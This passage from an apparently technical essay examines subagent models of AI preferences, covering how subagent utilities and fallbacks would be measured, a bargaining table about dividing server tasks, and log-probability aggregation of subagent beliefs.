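Jørgensen and colleagues also warn that calling a component an agent can be uninformative. Any component counts as an agent if its utility function can be the same for every outcome, because whatever it does is then optimal. A description in terms of subagents is useful only if it rules out some behaviour. The models discussed here do so in some cases, by predicting that Garrabrant's composite sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to each of its prizes and that Wentworth's committee sometimes refuses to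 swap two options in either direction.

### How would we measure a subagent's utility?

Even if we could identify the subagents, we would still need to measure their utilities. Maximizing the sum of utilities requires a common unit, maximizing the product of gains requires a fallback for each subagent, and equalizing gains requires both. Human negotiators reveal something about their fallbacks when they walk away, but a part of a neural network may never be able to walk away.

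The choice of fallback can decide both who loses and whether the AI wants the resource. On the server, suppose that disagreement leaves Alice with nothing but Bob with some of his tasks:

| Bob's fallback | Division before and after | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tasks | $(4,4) \to (6,3)$ | $16 \to 18$ |
| 1 task | $(4,4) \to (5,3.5)$ | $12 \to 12.5$ |
| 2 tasks | $(4,4) \to (4,4)$ | $8 \to 8$ |

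Before the acquisition, the division is $(4,4)$ under all three fallbacks, so an observer who saw only that division could not predict whether the AI would pay for more processor time.

Lee and colleagues avoid the measurement problem by defining utility as the logarithm of probability. This fixes both the unit and the zero, but it also gives more influence to subagents with more extreme probabilities. Suppose two subagents have equal weights, and one gives two outcomes probabilities of 99% and 1% while the other gives them 40% and 60%. The composite then gives the first outcome about 89%. Whether that is a fair compromise depends on whether the first subagent cares more about the outcome or is merely more confident in predicting it, and we cannot tell which from the probabilities alone.
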